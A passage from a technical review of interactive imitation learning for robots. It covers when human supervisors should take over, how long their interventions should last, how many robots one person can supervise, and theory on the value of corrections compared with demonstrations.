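| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The shares in this table are invented. Liu and colleagues varied the share given to corrections on two simulated tasks and found that one half worked best. They suggest that a smaller share wastes the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety. *Learning to Fold* gradually reduces the weight of the robot's actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

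The robot can also learn from the actions that led to a takeover instead of ignoring them. In Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a small robot car learns a cost for every action in every situation and always picks the cheapest. Training pushes these costs towards three conditions:

- Actions that the person watched without stepping in cost no more than a fixed limit.
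- The last 15 actions before a takeover cost more than that limit.
- During an intervention, the person's action costs less than any alternative.

A car trained only on the third condition may learn to recover perfectly, but it isn't trained to avoid needing a recovery. On a real right-hand turn, HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by a person, and Expert Intervention Learning needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the person. But HG-DAgger's car still weaved after 24 rounds, while the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning steered almost as smoothly as the person.

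*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) doesn't even require the person's actions to be good. The action that leads to a takeover earns a reward of −1, every other action earns 0, and the robot uses reinforcement learning to learn to avoid takeovers. A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives the car a poor action to copy, but the car can still learn from the timing that it should have acted differently earlier.

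The table shows results for a simulated walking robot, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The supervisors were programs of varying skill. In the "informed" column, they usually stepped in when their own action was clearly better than the robot's, as judged by a separate estimate of how well each action would turn out.

| Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers |
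|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| About 70 | 45 | 100 | 76 |
| About 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |

When takeovers were well timed, the robot learned to walk from a supervisor who could barely walk, whereas random takeovers left it no better than that supervisor. The "informed" supervisors walked poorly but were good at judging when to take over, and when Luo and colleagues made that judgement worse, the learned policies got worse too. People can also be better at judging when to take over than at operating the robot. With a person supervising, a real robot took six rounds, or 20 minutes, to learn to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and then succeeded every time.

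*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the moments when nobody steps in. According to USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, its model assumes that a person takes over when they prefer their own way of acting to what they expect the robot to do. If the person keeps watching instead, that is some evidence that the robot is doing well.

### When the robot chooses the moment

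If the robot asks for help, the start of the intervention shows only that a score crossed a threshold. If ThriftyDAgger raises a false alarm while the robot is stacking cubes normally, a penalty on the last action would teach the robot to avoid a harmless action. Most gates are more informative than random timing, but the penalty can be only as accurate as the gate.

Under a robot gate, the learner can't count its actions as good enough just because it didn't request help, since the supervisor may be answering emails while the robot scratches the table. Ignoring a fixed two seconds before each takeover is also doubtful, because this removes good actions after a false alarm and keeps many bad ones after a late alarm. Reward-DAgger's long window, for example, covers 11 seconds.

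Giving corrections extra weight is easier to justify, because they are scarce whether the human or the robot chose when to intervene. Li and colleagues draw 70 per cent of their training examples from corrections in simulation. But this works best if the corrections concentrate on what the robot can't do. If the gate triggers interventions at the wrong time, the extra weight goes to actions the robot has already mastered.

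A supervisor could press a button after each takeover to say whether it came too early or too late. The system in *TimelyDAgger* instead tries to infer this from the supervisor's first few actions.

### Adjusting the threshold after each takeover

A VLA policy has one part that interprets images and instructions and another that generates actions. TimelyDAgger monitors the features, a long list of numbers, that pass between them. Before the robot starts work, the system computes these features for the original demonstrations and finds the main directions in which they vary, a standard technique called principal component analysis. While the robot runs, the system measures how far the current features lie outside those directions:

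score = ‖(I − P)(z − μ)‖.

Here z is the current list of features, μ is their average over the demonstrations, and (I − P) removes everything along the main directions. With three features, the demonstrations might vary only in the first two. If the current values then differed from the average by 4, 3 and 2, the score would be 2.

The robot calls the expert when the score exceeds a threshold. The designer initially sets this threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs would exceed it at any point. After each takeover, the system adjusts the threshold for later episodes:

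- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold goes down.
- If the expert doesn't do this and the policy would have acted much as the expert did, the request probably came too early, so the threshold goes up.
- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

The system multiplies the threshold by e^(−β) to lower it and by e^β to raise it. With β = 0.1, a threshold of 2.00 would fall to 1.81 or rise to 2.21. On two simulated tasks, with the same number of expert actions, policies succeeded more often when the system adjusted the threshold than when the threshold stayed fixed.

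The expert was a program in all the simulations. With human experts, both signals could bias the threshold downward. A person's first movement may only bring their hand into line with the robot's, which could look like a reversal and lower the threshold. Because people's actions vary, they may seldom stay close to the policy's even after an unnecessary takeover, so the threshold would rarely rise. The robot might then ask for help earlier and earlier.

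### Later takeovers with the same amount of expert data

In the most direct test of timing, a simulated robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it in its place. The robot had learned the task with the object in certain poses, and the researchers then changed the pose so that only the grasp was unfamiliar. A program took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the episode. The training sets for the six steps contained equal numbers of expert actions, and the training settings were the same.

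The policy succeeded 42 per cent of the time after training on immediate takeovers by the program, and 78 per cent after training on takeovers at step 80. An immediate takeover uses expert actions on opening the drawer, which the robot can already do. If an episode lasts 200 steps, the difficult grasp begins just after step 100, and the expert always continues to the end, then 1,000 expert actions provide five examples of the grasp with immediate takeovers and ten with takeovers at step 100.

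The later takeovers also require ten calls instead of five, so they burden the supervisor more even though the amount of expert data is the same. Counting one switch per takeover, the burden is 5L + 1,000 with five calls and 10L + 1,000 with ten. For a robot that acts 30 times a second, the middle estimate from the takeover studies is L = 71, which makes the burden of the later takeovers 26 per cent higher. That increase is worthwhile if the robot learns nearly twice as much.

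The drawer experiment covers only one task, so it doesn't show that later takeovers are better in general. In the walking-robot experiments by Zhu, Meger and Dudek, later takeovers produced worse policies because the supervisor stepped in after the robot had gone wrong. Spencer and colleagues found that an intermediate tolerance for mistakes worked best with their simulated car. A supervisor who stepped in at the slightest flaw used up many actions and kept the car out of varied situations, while a very tolerant one provided too few corrections. The best moment is therefore probably shortly before the part the robot can't do. The drawer experiment could use a fixed step because the researchers had chosen the difficulty themselves, whereas a gate has to detect it.

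TimelyDAgger's gate seems to do this fairly well. Across 15 simulated combinations of task and policy, its policies succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52 per cent for Diff-DAgger and 47 per cent for a method labelled human-gated. That method used a rule that took over after a failure in place of a real person, so its result is weak evidence of how well people would do, since they can step in earlier. TimelyDAgger also did best with a real robot plugging in a cable, but those results come from selected sequences of 30 trials, and the selection may have affected the comparison.

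### Do longer interventions help?

LazyDAgger's ablations and the threshold tests by Lemmel and colleagues suggest that robots learn more when the supervisor stays in control for longer. But Tang and Zhi (2026) argue in *AutoIntervene* that overlong interventions weaken the training data. People who choose when to hand back control may wait until well after the robot has recovered, and the recording then ends with actions the policy could already perform.

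This could happen because new corrections always make up a third of the training examples in their system. If 40 of the 60 actions in a typical intervention deal with the failure, they account for 22 per cent of all training examples. If the operator keeps control for another 60 actions, their share falls to 11 per cent.

AutoIntervene's gate compares the robot's camera images and planned actions with a memory of successful runs. It calls the operator after two poor matches in a row and returns control after two good ones. A match is poor if either of its two scores falls in the worst 5 per cent of scores from held-out demonstrations. It is good only if both scores are outside the worst 30 per cent, so the gate has hysteresis like LazyDAgger's.

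Tang and Zhi compared this gate with an operator who chose when to start and end each intervention, on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot. After two rounds of corrections, the policies trained with AutoIntervene succeeded in 80 per cent of tests, and those trained without it in 69 per cent. The operator spent an average of 123 seconds per task at the controls with AutoIntervene and 180 seconds without it. Each method had 175 tests, so the difference in success is unlikely to be chance variation between tests, though there were only 25 tests of each method per task.

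However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervention length, because the automatic gate also started interventions at different points. On one task, packing a towel into a box, AutoIntervene used more operator time than the manual method (112 seconds against 83) but produced a better policy (84 per cent success against 60). Less human data can't explain that result, although a larger number of shorter interventions might. The reported times may contain an error, because each method's first-round time is exactly the same on two different tasks.

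The drawer experiment supports the dilution idea more directly. The program always finished the episode, so interventions that started later were also shorter, and these produced better policies from the same number of expert actions. The surplus actions came at the beginning of the longer interventions instead of the end, but they took up space in the training set in the same way.

Both claims may be true, because only the drawer experiment fixed the number of human actions. Lemmel and colleagues changed the return threshold without fixing that number, so longer interventions could provide more data. In the drawer experiment, longer interventions meant fewer of them. A robot could well learn more from a long intervention than from a short one, but less from each human action in it. The best length should also change during training. An early policy needs help with most of the task, so little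 of a long intervention covers what it can already do. Once the policy fails only at the grasp, most of a long intervention covers steps it can already perform.

An experiment could separate these explanations without much extra human work. A person would take over at the same point in every episode and continue to the end. The researchers would then cut the recordings to different lengths and train policies on them, once with equal numbers of interventions and once with equal numbers of actions. If the longer recordings produced better policies in the first comparison and the shorter ones did in the second, there would be no conflict. The experiment would still miss any additional takeovers needed because the robot regained control too early and failed again.

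Tang and Zhi also compared their method, AutoIntervene, with an adapted version of LazyDAgger. In ten trials, they moved a box five centimetres so that the robot's grasp failed. AutoIntervene called the operator and returned control correctly every time. The LazyDAgger version called the operator correctly in four trials but never returned control correctly, because the policy's actions continued to differ from the operator's, as one would expect if human actions vary. The test covered one stage of one task, and Tang and Zhi had adapted the competing method to a policy it was not designed for.

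### Staying in control until the end

TimelyDAgger, like Reward-DAgger, leaves the expert in charge until the episode ends. The robot therefore never takes back control mid-task, when it might immediately fail again, but the expert takes some actions that the robot could have taken itself.

Suppose the robot could continue safely, but the supervisor performs the last n actions instead. According to the burden formula, this adds n actions and saves one switch, so the supervisor loses time whenever n is greater than L. With the middle estimate of 2.4 seconds per switch, finishing the episode would save time only if less than 2.4 seconds of the task remained. Even that threshold is too high, because much of the estimate is the time people need to resume their own work, which they must do either way. The remaining reasons to finish the episode are that it is simpler and that, in some tasks, the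 robot is likely to fail again.

In the system by Lin and colleagues, the network that learns when to call a helper program also learns when to return control to the policy. Because the helpers are programs, such a system can switch control many more times while it learns than a person would tolerate.

In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), when a two-armed robot is about to fail, the supervisor moves it back to a familiar position, then completes the current step, such as getting a shirt collar onto a hanger. The episode then ends, without the supervisor handing back control or finishing the task. The researchers wanted to avoid recording later steps from situations that a mixture of human and robot control had produced.

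Moving the robot backwards teaches it to try again, even though this doesn't advance the task. Retreating takes less precision than putting the collar on the hanger and should be easier to learn, because the robot can make a fresh attempt from many positions, while few positions put the collar on correctly. If each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the robot can always retreat after a failure, it succeeds within three attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. On three real tasks and one in simulation, Hu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with a tenth of the data-collection time.

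TimelyDAgger's threshold rule would wrongly count every one of these interventions as requested too late, because an operator who follows the RaC procedure always begins by undoing the robot's last movement. Ending the episode early also leaves the shirt half hung, which is acceptable during training but not when the robot is meant to do useful work, and someone has to reset the scene before the next attempt.

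## Can one person supervise several robots this way?

When one person supervises several robots, switching still has a cost, and a robot that needs help may also have to wait while the supervisor helps another.

### Three robots and a memory game

The closest test of switching costs in people is the three-robot study by Hoque and colleagues, in which ten people played a card-matching game between requests for help. The simulated robots threaded rings over pegs. When a robot needed help, participants heard a chime, switched to another screen and steered the robot with the keyboard. If several robots needed help, participants helped them in the order of their requests, then returned to the game. Each person tried four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each. One of these, HG-DAgger, left no time for the game because participants had to watch the robots throughout.

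The table gives averages per session, with the spread between participants after the ± sign.

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 ± 4.8 | 10.0 ± 2.1 | 7.9 ± 2.1 | 10.6 ± 2.5 |
| Human actions | 234.1 ± 31.8 | 219.5 ± 43.3 | 179.4 ± 34.9 | 198.0 ± 32.1 |
| Pairs found | 17.7 ± 8.2 | 20.9 ± 7.9 | 33.0 ± 8.5 | no game |
| Tasks completed by the three robots | 3.0 ± 2.4 | 5.1 ± 1.7 | 9.2 ± 2.0 | 5.1 ± 1.9 |
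| Steps each robot spent idle | 38.4 ± 14.1 | 37.1 ± 20.5 | 25.8 ± 19.3 | – |

The comparison between SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger is the most useful, because LazyDAgger had less than half as many interventions but only 6 per cent fewer human actions. Participants found an average of 3.2 more pairs with LazyDAgger. If the spreads are standard deviations, treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 fewer pairs to 11 more. The same people used both methods, which makes the comparison more precise if good players did well with both. But the two sets of scores would need a correlation of about 0.85 for the difference to be statistically significant, and readers can't calculate the correlation from the published averages.

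The gain was small because participants played at nearly the same pace with both methods and LazyDAgger gave them only 29 more seconds to play per session (194 instead of 165).

Participants may also have lost some playing time with each intervention, for example because they forgot where the cards were. Based on the averages, this loss was close to zero, but the margin of error is about five seconds per intervention. That range includes 4.7 seconds, the middle estimate for two switches from the takeover studies. The results are therefore too imprecise to show whether avoiding 12 interventions saved people almost a minute or nothing. Participants also left the game less often than the table suggests, since they sometimes helped two robots in a row.

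Hoque and colleagues report that SafeDAgger frustrated participants because they often couldn't make much progress in the game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

ThriftyDAgger's advantage is much clearer. Participants found 58 per cent more pairs than with LazyDAgger, and the robots completed 80 per cent more tasks. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten participants. ThriftyDAgger needed only about two fewer interventions per session, though it reduced the number of human actions by 18 per cent, so its advantage probably comes mainly from better-timed requests for help. Even with HG-DAgger, where participants gave the robots their full attention, the robots completed no more tasks than with LazyDAgger.

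### When several robots need help at once

With SafeDAgger, each robot spent 11 per cent of the session idle because the participant was busy with another one. LazyDAgger barely changed this. It halved the number of interventions but doubled their average length, from about 11 actions to 22, so robots waited about half as often but twice as long each time.

Researchers who study the control of several robots describe this situation with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) uses them to define fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003 for how many similar robots one person can operate:

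fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

For a robot that asks for help, neglect time is the time it works alone between interventions. In the three-robot study, it averaged 32 steps with SafeDAgger, 72 with LazyDAgger and 100 with ThriftyDAgger. The interventions lasted 11, 22 and 23 steps, so the fan-outs are 4.0, 4.3 and 5.4.

Fan-out varies widely between tasks. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't, so each robot took up 43 or 60 per cent of a person's time, respectively. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated search robots. Adding robots brought diminishing returns beyond about eight.

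Fan-out is an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise, because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time. Suppose each robot works alone for 30 steps on average and then needs help for 10, which gives a fan-out of four. One person could keep four such robots going without any waiting only if no two needed help at once.

A standard queueing model shows what happens when requests come at random. Let r be interaction time divided by neglect time, here 1/3. If both times vary according to an exponential distribution, the probability that n out of N robots need help at a given moment is proportional to

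N! / (N − n)! × rⁿ.

With two robots, the values for n = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2/3 and 2/9, which correspond to probabilities of 53, 35 and 12 per cent. The person is therefore busy 47 per cent of the time. One of the two robots is waiting 12 per cent of the time, so each robot waits 6 per cent of the time on average.

| Robots | Time the person is busy | Robots working alone, on average | Time each robot spends waiting |
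|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.75 | 0% |
| 2 | 47% | 1.4 | 6% |
| 3 | 65% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 4 | 79% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 8 | 99% | 3.0 | 50% |

The table's figures for three robots are close to those from the SafeDAgger sessions, in which participants were busy for 67 per cent of the steps and robots waited for 11 per cent. Going from four robots to eight keeps only 0.6 more working on average, because the others wait in the queue.

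The model also explains why LazyDAgger didn't reduce the waiting. If a gate doubles both neglect time and interaction time, r stays the same, and so does every figure in the table. Merging short interventions into long ones therefore reduces switching but not queueing. The queue gets shorter only if the robots need less help in total, as they did with ThriftyDAgger.

Sharing supervisors is another way to reduce waiting. If two people share six of these robots, each robot waits 7 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if each person looks after three of their own. However, supervisors who share robots may take longer to understand a robot's situation, because somebody else may have helped it last.

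### How switching lowers the number of robots

The fan-out formula leaves out the time lost in switching. A busy supervisor who goes straight from one robot to the next makes one switch per intervention, and the next robot waits while they do so. With switching latency L, the limit becomes

robots per person = (neglect time + L + interaction time) / (L + interaction time).

At about two seconds per human action, a typical LazyDAgger intervention in the three-robot study lasted over 40 seconds. If each switch took 2.4 seconds, the middle estimate from the takeover studies, the limit would fall only from 4.3 robots to 4.1 with LazyDAgger, and from 4.0 to 3.7 with SafeDAgger, which had shorter interventions.

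Switching matters more once robots have learned their task. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the cable-routing robot asked for help six times in 15 attempts. It worked alone for 919 actions, and a person controlled it for 23. At one action a second, neglect time is 153 seconds and interaction time only 3.8. One person could in principle look after 41 such robots if switching took no time, but only 26 with the middle estimate of switching time and 18 with the high estimate of 5.3 seconds. Six requests are too few for a reliable forecast, but at the high estimate, a switch takes longer than the help itself.

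Studies of uncrewed aircraft suggest that such losses are realistic. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to a model of how many aircraft one person can control. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) summarises the three kinds of waiting. An aircraft waits while the operator works out and carries out a solution, while the operator is busy with other aircraft, and while the operator becomes aware of a new situation.

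Including these waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. Even when the aircraft were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 per cent. These predictions come from a simulation of aircraft, so the percentages may not apply to robot arms. But they suggest that the need to understand each new situation limits how many robots a person can supervise, even when the robots rarely ask for help.

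### Sending people where they help most

Serving robots in the order in which they ask ignores how urgently each one needs help. Fleet-DAgger, the family of methods for which Hoque and colleagues introduced ROHE, ranks the robots instead. At every time step, it assigns supervisors as follows:

1. The system gives each robot a priority score.
2. Supervisors who haven't yet spent a minimum time with their robot stay with it. After that, they stay only while its priority remains high.
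3. Each free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest priority among those without help.
4. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

The minimum time prevents supervisors from switching back and forth between robots. It serves a similar purpose to LazyDAgger's gap between thresholds, but it depends on elapsed time rather than a measure of whether the robot is ready.

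The team's preferred version helps stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, though, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that a freed robot would soon get stuck again. Supervisors can teach the policy more by correcting the robots that are still moving.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors on two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand turned a cube. The ROHE was up to 8.8 times that of the baseline methods. The size of that advantage is a poor guide to how well the robots could work alone afterwards. In tests without further corrections, the two-legged robots completed 771 tasks, compared with 746 for policies trained with random assignment of supervisors. The four-legged robots completed 257, compared with 207. On the cube task, random assignment did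 better, with 7,360 successes compared with 6,033.

The team also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the walking tasks, the robots succeeded more often with more supervisors, but 50 were hardly better than 25. ROHE was highest with 10. A single supervisor spent all their time freeing stuck robots and still couldn't keep up.

On this evidence, ten robots is not a realistic target for one human supervisor. The supervisors were programs that switched between robots instantly. Their interventions could be as short as five steps, which is a sixth of a second for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

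In the physical experiment, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart. Each arm had to push a cube to a target, and the supervisor chose one of four pushes over the internet. That is two robots per person, fewer than in the memory-game study. The preferred method again had the highest ROHE, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which can make the policy uncertain when it doesn't need help.

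### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

According to *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), most systems that learn from human corrections still need roughly one operator per robot, because someone has to notice when a robot fails. ARMADA uses a program to detect failures. The program compares the policy's internal features during an attempt with those from every demonstration, and measures how far the attempt is from the closest match. If the distance exceeds a threshold based on successful attempts, a request for help joins a queue, and the next free operator answers the oldest request.

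If the robot has disturbed the scene, it first moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. For example, if the robot knocks over a cup of marbles, a remote operator can't pick them up. A fleet like this therefore needs people near the robots as well as remote operators.

The detector's balanced accuracy was nearly 95 per cent on four real tasks. Yu and colleagues report a more than fourfold increase in success rate and less than half the intervention rate compared with earlier methods. These figures don't measure how often operators moved from one robot to another or how long robots waited for them.

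False alarms also add up across a fleet. Suppose a gate interrupts 5 per cent of successful attempts. One robot that finishes an attempt every three minutes would interrupt its operator needlessly about once an hour. Ten such robots together would do so about every six minutes.

Other fleets still rely on people to notice problems. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, packed shoes and made tea, cocktails and fruit juice. An operator decided when to step in, and the policy learned by reinforcement learning from the operator's corrections and the robots' own successes and failures. After four hours, during which the robots collected about 60 hours of experience, the policy reached an average score of 95 per cent. On the four longest tasks it scored 91 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for HG-DAgger in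 the same time.

The robots' own attempts therefore seem to have added useful information, but someone still had to watch for mistakes. Sixty hours of experience would take 60 hours of human attention if each person watched one robot, or 15 if each watched four. Wang and colleagues' main results are success scores and task times, so we can't tell from them how many robots each operator watched or how often control switched between robot and operator.

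As the fleet grew in the human-gated first stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with up to 96 robots, success levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third. This may be because people could not monitor and correct so many robots, according to the study. But the data also changed with fleet size, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

The first stage also shows how frequent switching can waste training data. The policy learned from sequences of 30 consecutive actions, and normally all 30 had to come from a person. If the robot resumes control afterwards, an intervention of 60 actions contains 31 such sequences, and one of 300 contains 271. A person who performs 600 actions would provide 310 sequences in ten interventions of 60 actions, but 542 in two interventions of 300. The system also discarded the first few sequences after each takeover, because people may hesitate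 or move abruptly at first. An intervention shorter than a second could provide no training data.

In the second stage, operators no longer made corrections, but people still had to judge attempts and reset scenes. During one run, 96 robots packing phones into boxes finished 24 attempts a minute. If judging and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, it would keep 12 people busy, or one for every eight robots. If it took a minute, it would need 24 people, or one for every four robots. These times are assumptions, but they show that a fleet can need many people even without takeovers.

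### Warehouses and driverless taxis

Hoque and colleagues report that Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox already use remote operators to help robots that are at risk or can't make progress. They don't say how many robots each operator supervises, and that number would be hard to interpret without knowing how long each request for help takes.

Suppose a company has 20 robots for each operator on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds of the operator's time, including the switch, each robot can ask for help at most once every ten minutes on average. If each request takes five minutes, the limit is once every 100 minutes. A company could therefore have the same ratio with robots that need brief help often or long help rarely. Both limits assume that the operator never rests, and robots would wait a long time if requests came at random.

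The number of robots per operator also depends on what the operator does. Answering a car's query about a blocked road takes less time than steering it past the obstacle, but only steering produces the kind of recorded actions these methods learn from. The ratio also depends on which operators a company counts. If robots run around the clock and operators work eight-hour shifts, 20 robots per operator on duty means fewer than seven per operator employed.

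## Is asking a person for help worth more than recording extra demonstrations?

A supervisor with a free hour can answer a robot's requests for help or record more demonstrations. Recording involves hardly any switching, because the supervisor stays at the controls throughout. To justify the interruptions, corrections therefore have to be more useful per minute than demonstrations. Whether theory predicts this advantage depends on how one counts the supervisor's work, in whole episodes or in single actions.

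### Counting whole episodes

DAgger's original bound grows in proportion to the number of steps T, while the bound for behaviour cloning grows with T². Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this gap largely disappears if behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training minimises the sum of log(1/probability of the supervisor's action) over all recorded steps. A step where the policy gave the supervisor's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a step where it gave that action a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

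Let n be the number of demonstrations, M the number of candidate policies the algorithm chooses from, and R the highest total cost an episode can have. With 95 per cent probability,

J(learned policy) ≤ J(supervisor) + 8R·log(40M)/n.

T does not appear in this bound. If all that matters is whether the shirt ends up folded, R is 1 for both 100 actions and 10,000. With a million candidate policies, 1,400 demonstrations would then guarantee a failure rate at most 10 percentage points above the supervisor's. If every step can incur a loss of 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, as DAgger's does.

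The proof considers episodes in which the robot and the supervisor would disagree at least once. Until they first disagree, both pass through the same states, so the chance of such an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. A disagreement adds at most R to the cost, so the extra cost is at most R times that chance. Training on the demonstrations with the logarithmic loss directly limits this chance to roughly log M/n. The older analysis limited the average error per step to about log M/n and then had to multiply that limit by T.

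Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this in general. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm has an extra cost of at least a constant times T/n, even if the supervisor labels every state the robot visits in n episodes.

The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate policies acts exactly as the supervisor does.
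- The robot uses the same network at every step. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, DAgger could need fewer episodes.
- The supervisor always chooses the same action in the same state. If their choices vary, halving the extra cost can take four times as many demonstrations, though interaction still gives no general advantage.

The phrase "in general" also allows for exceptions. In one example by Foster and colleagues, the supervisor's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a bad first action is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger only has to learn the correction. The researchers call such examples somewhat contrived.

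Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between the learned policy and the expert. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

### Robot arms are a harder case

The proof requires the policy to match the supervisor exactly most of the time, which is possible when the policy chooses among a few moves. With continuous actions, even a tiny difference counts as a disagreement, so the guarantee gives no useful limit. The guarantee therefore does not contradict the exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for smooth, deterministic policies in that setting.

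Their example involves a stable system, in which disturbances die away by themselves. In simulations of that system, a diffusion policy had smaller errors than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing several actions between observations reduced them further. For unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip, Simchowitz and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in the worst case, errors grow exponentially for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses.

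Sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent this, so a smaller set with deliberate variation may be more useful than a thousand nearly identical ones. Adding noise during recording, as in DART, can also provide some of that variation, so the theorem does not show that corrections are the most efficient way to get it.

### Counting single labels

In the problem that Foster and colleagues used to rule out a general advantage, the state never changes during an episode. Labels for all T steps then contain no more information than a label for one of them. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, point this out and count labelled states instead of episodes. Their version of DAgger, called STAGGER, repeats four steps:

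1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy.
2. The system picks one state at random from the attempt.
3. The supervisor gives the correct action for that state.
4. The system updates the policy before the next attempt.

The guarantee depends on μ, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on. (DAgger's original bound uses u for this quantity.) After N queries, the extra cost is at most about

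μT·log M/N.

Suppose a query costs the supervisor C times as much as one action in a demonstration. For the price of N queries, they could record CN actions, or CN/T complete demonstrations. Ignoring constants, the bound for behaviour cloning is then RT·log M/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee if

C < R/μ.

If an episode can cost up to 100 and a single mistake at most 5 (μ), a query can cost up to 20 times as much as a demonstrated action and still be worthwhile. But μ depends on the worst mistake in any state, so the theoretical advantage of querying disappears if one mistake can ruin the whole task, however unlikely that mistake is.

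As in DAgger's proof, the robot's extra cost is at most μ times the number of steps at which it disagrees with the supervisor in states it reaches itself. A state picked at random from the robot's own attempt is a fair sample of those states, so each query helps estimate how often the two disagree there.

The algorithm also learns quickly from its mistakes. It starts by giving all M candidate policies equal weight, and at each step it draws one at random, according to the weights, to choose the action. After a query, it discards the candidates that disagree with the supervisor. If the robot had an even chance of choosing wrongly, this removes half of the weight. With a million candidates, that can happen only about 20 times before only the supervisor's own policy remains. The expected number of mistakes in the queried states is therefore limited by log M, and the average per query falls in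 proportion to 1/N.

This argument assumes that the algorithm updates after every label. If the supervisor labels a whole attempt at once, the algorithm can't use the earlier labels to choose the later states, which in the worst case multiplies the number of labels needed by T.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with programs as supervisors and episodes of 1,000 steps. With half as many labels, it matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks, though the advantage was smaller for the four-legged ant and the hopping robot. A variant that labelled whole attempts did much worse than STAGGER on two tasks, because the untrained robot's attempts were full of similar, unhelpful states. The variant did nearly as well as STAGGER on the other two, where attempts ended when the robot fell over.

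These robots have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than for the theory. The comparison also leaves out the robot's time. Collecting 1,200 labels from complete attempts takes 1.2 million robot steps, or 11 hours for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

Queries and demonstrations can be combined. Li and Zhang describe an imaginary driver on a cliff edge, where a wrong move is fatal, next to a safe slope and a rest area. The expert never stops in the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A learner that relies only on queries keeps falling off the cliff before it reaches the rest area. Demonstrating the cliff edge and answering a handful of queries in the rest area solves the problem with much less expert effort than either method alone. On the four simulated robots, a suitable mix also did best when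 a query counted as twice the effort of a demonstrated action. Most of the robot systems described above already start from demonstrations, so the practical question is when to switch from recording demonstrations to answering requests.

### What switching does to the price

Li and Zhang treat C as a constant that depends on the application. The burden formula suggests what it might be for a robot's supervisor, although this calculation goes beyond their result. If the supervisor breaks off other work to give a single action, they make two switches and perform one action, so C = 2L + 1. If they stay for k actions, the cost per label is

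C = (2L + k)/k.

With L = 10, an intervention of a single action is as much work for the supervisor as 21 demonstrated actions, slightly more than the limit of 20 in the example. In an intervention of ten actions, each action is only as much work as 3 demonstrated actions.

| Switching latency L | One action | 10 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (middle estimate, one action per 5 seconds) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
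| 10 | 21 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 71 (middle estimate, 30 actions per second) | 143 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 160 (high estimate, 30 actions per second) | 321 | 33 | 7.4 |

The theorem does not apply to the last two columns. It requires states that the robot's own policy reached, but during an intervention the policy reaches only the first state, and the supervisor's actions lead to the rest. Even the first state is not a random sample, because a gate or a watching person chooses when to intervene. The policy also can't learn from one label before the next arrives. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short correction may cost less than separate queries for each of its states, but they leave a cost model for interventions to future work.

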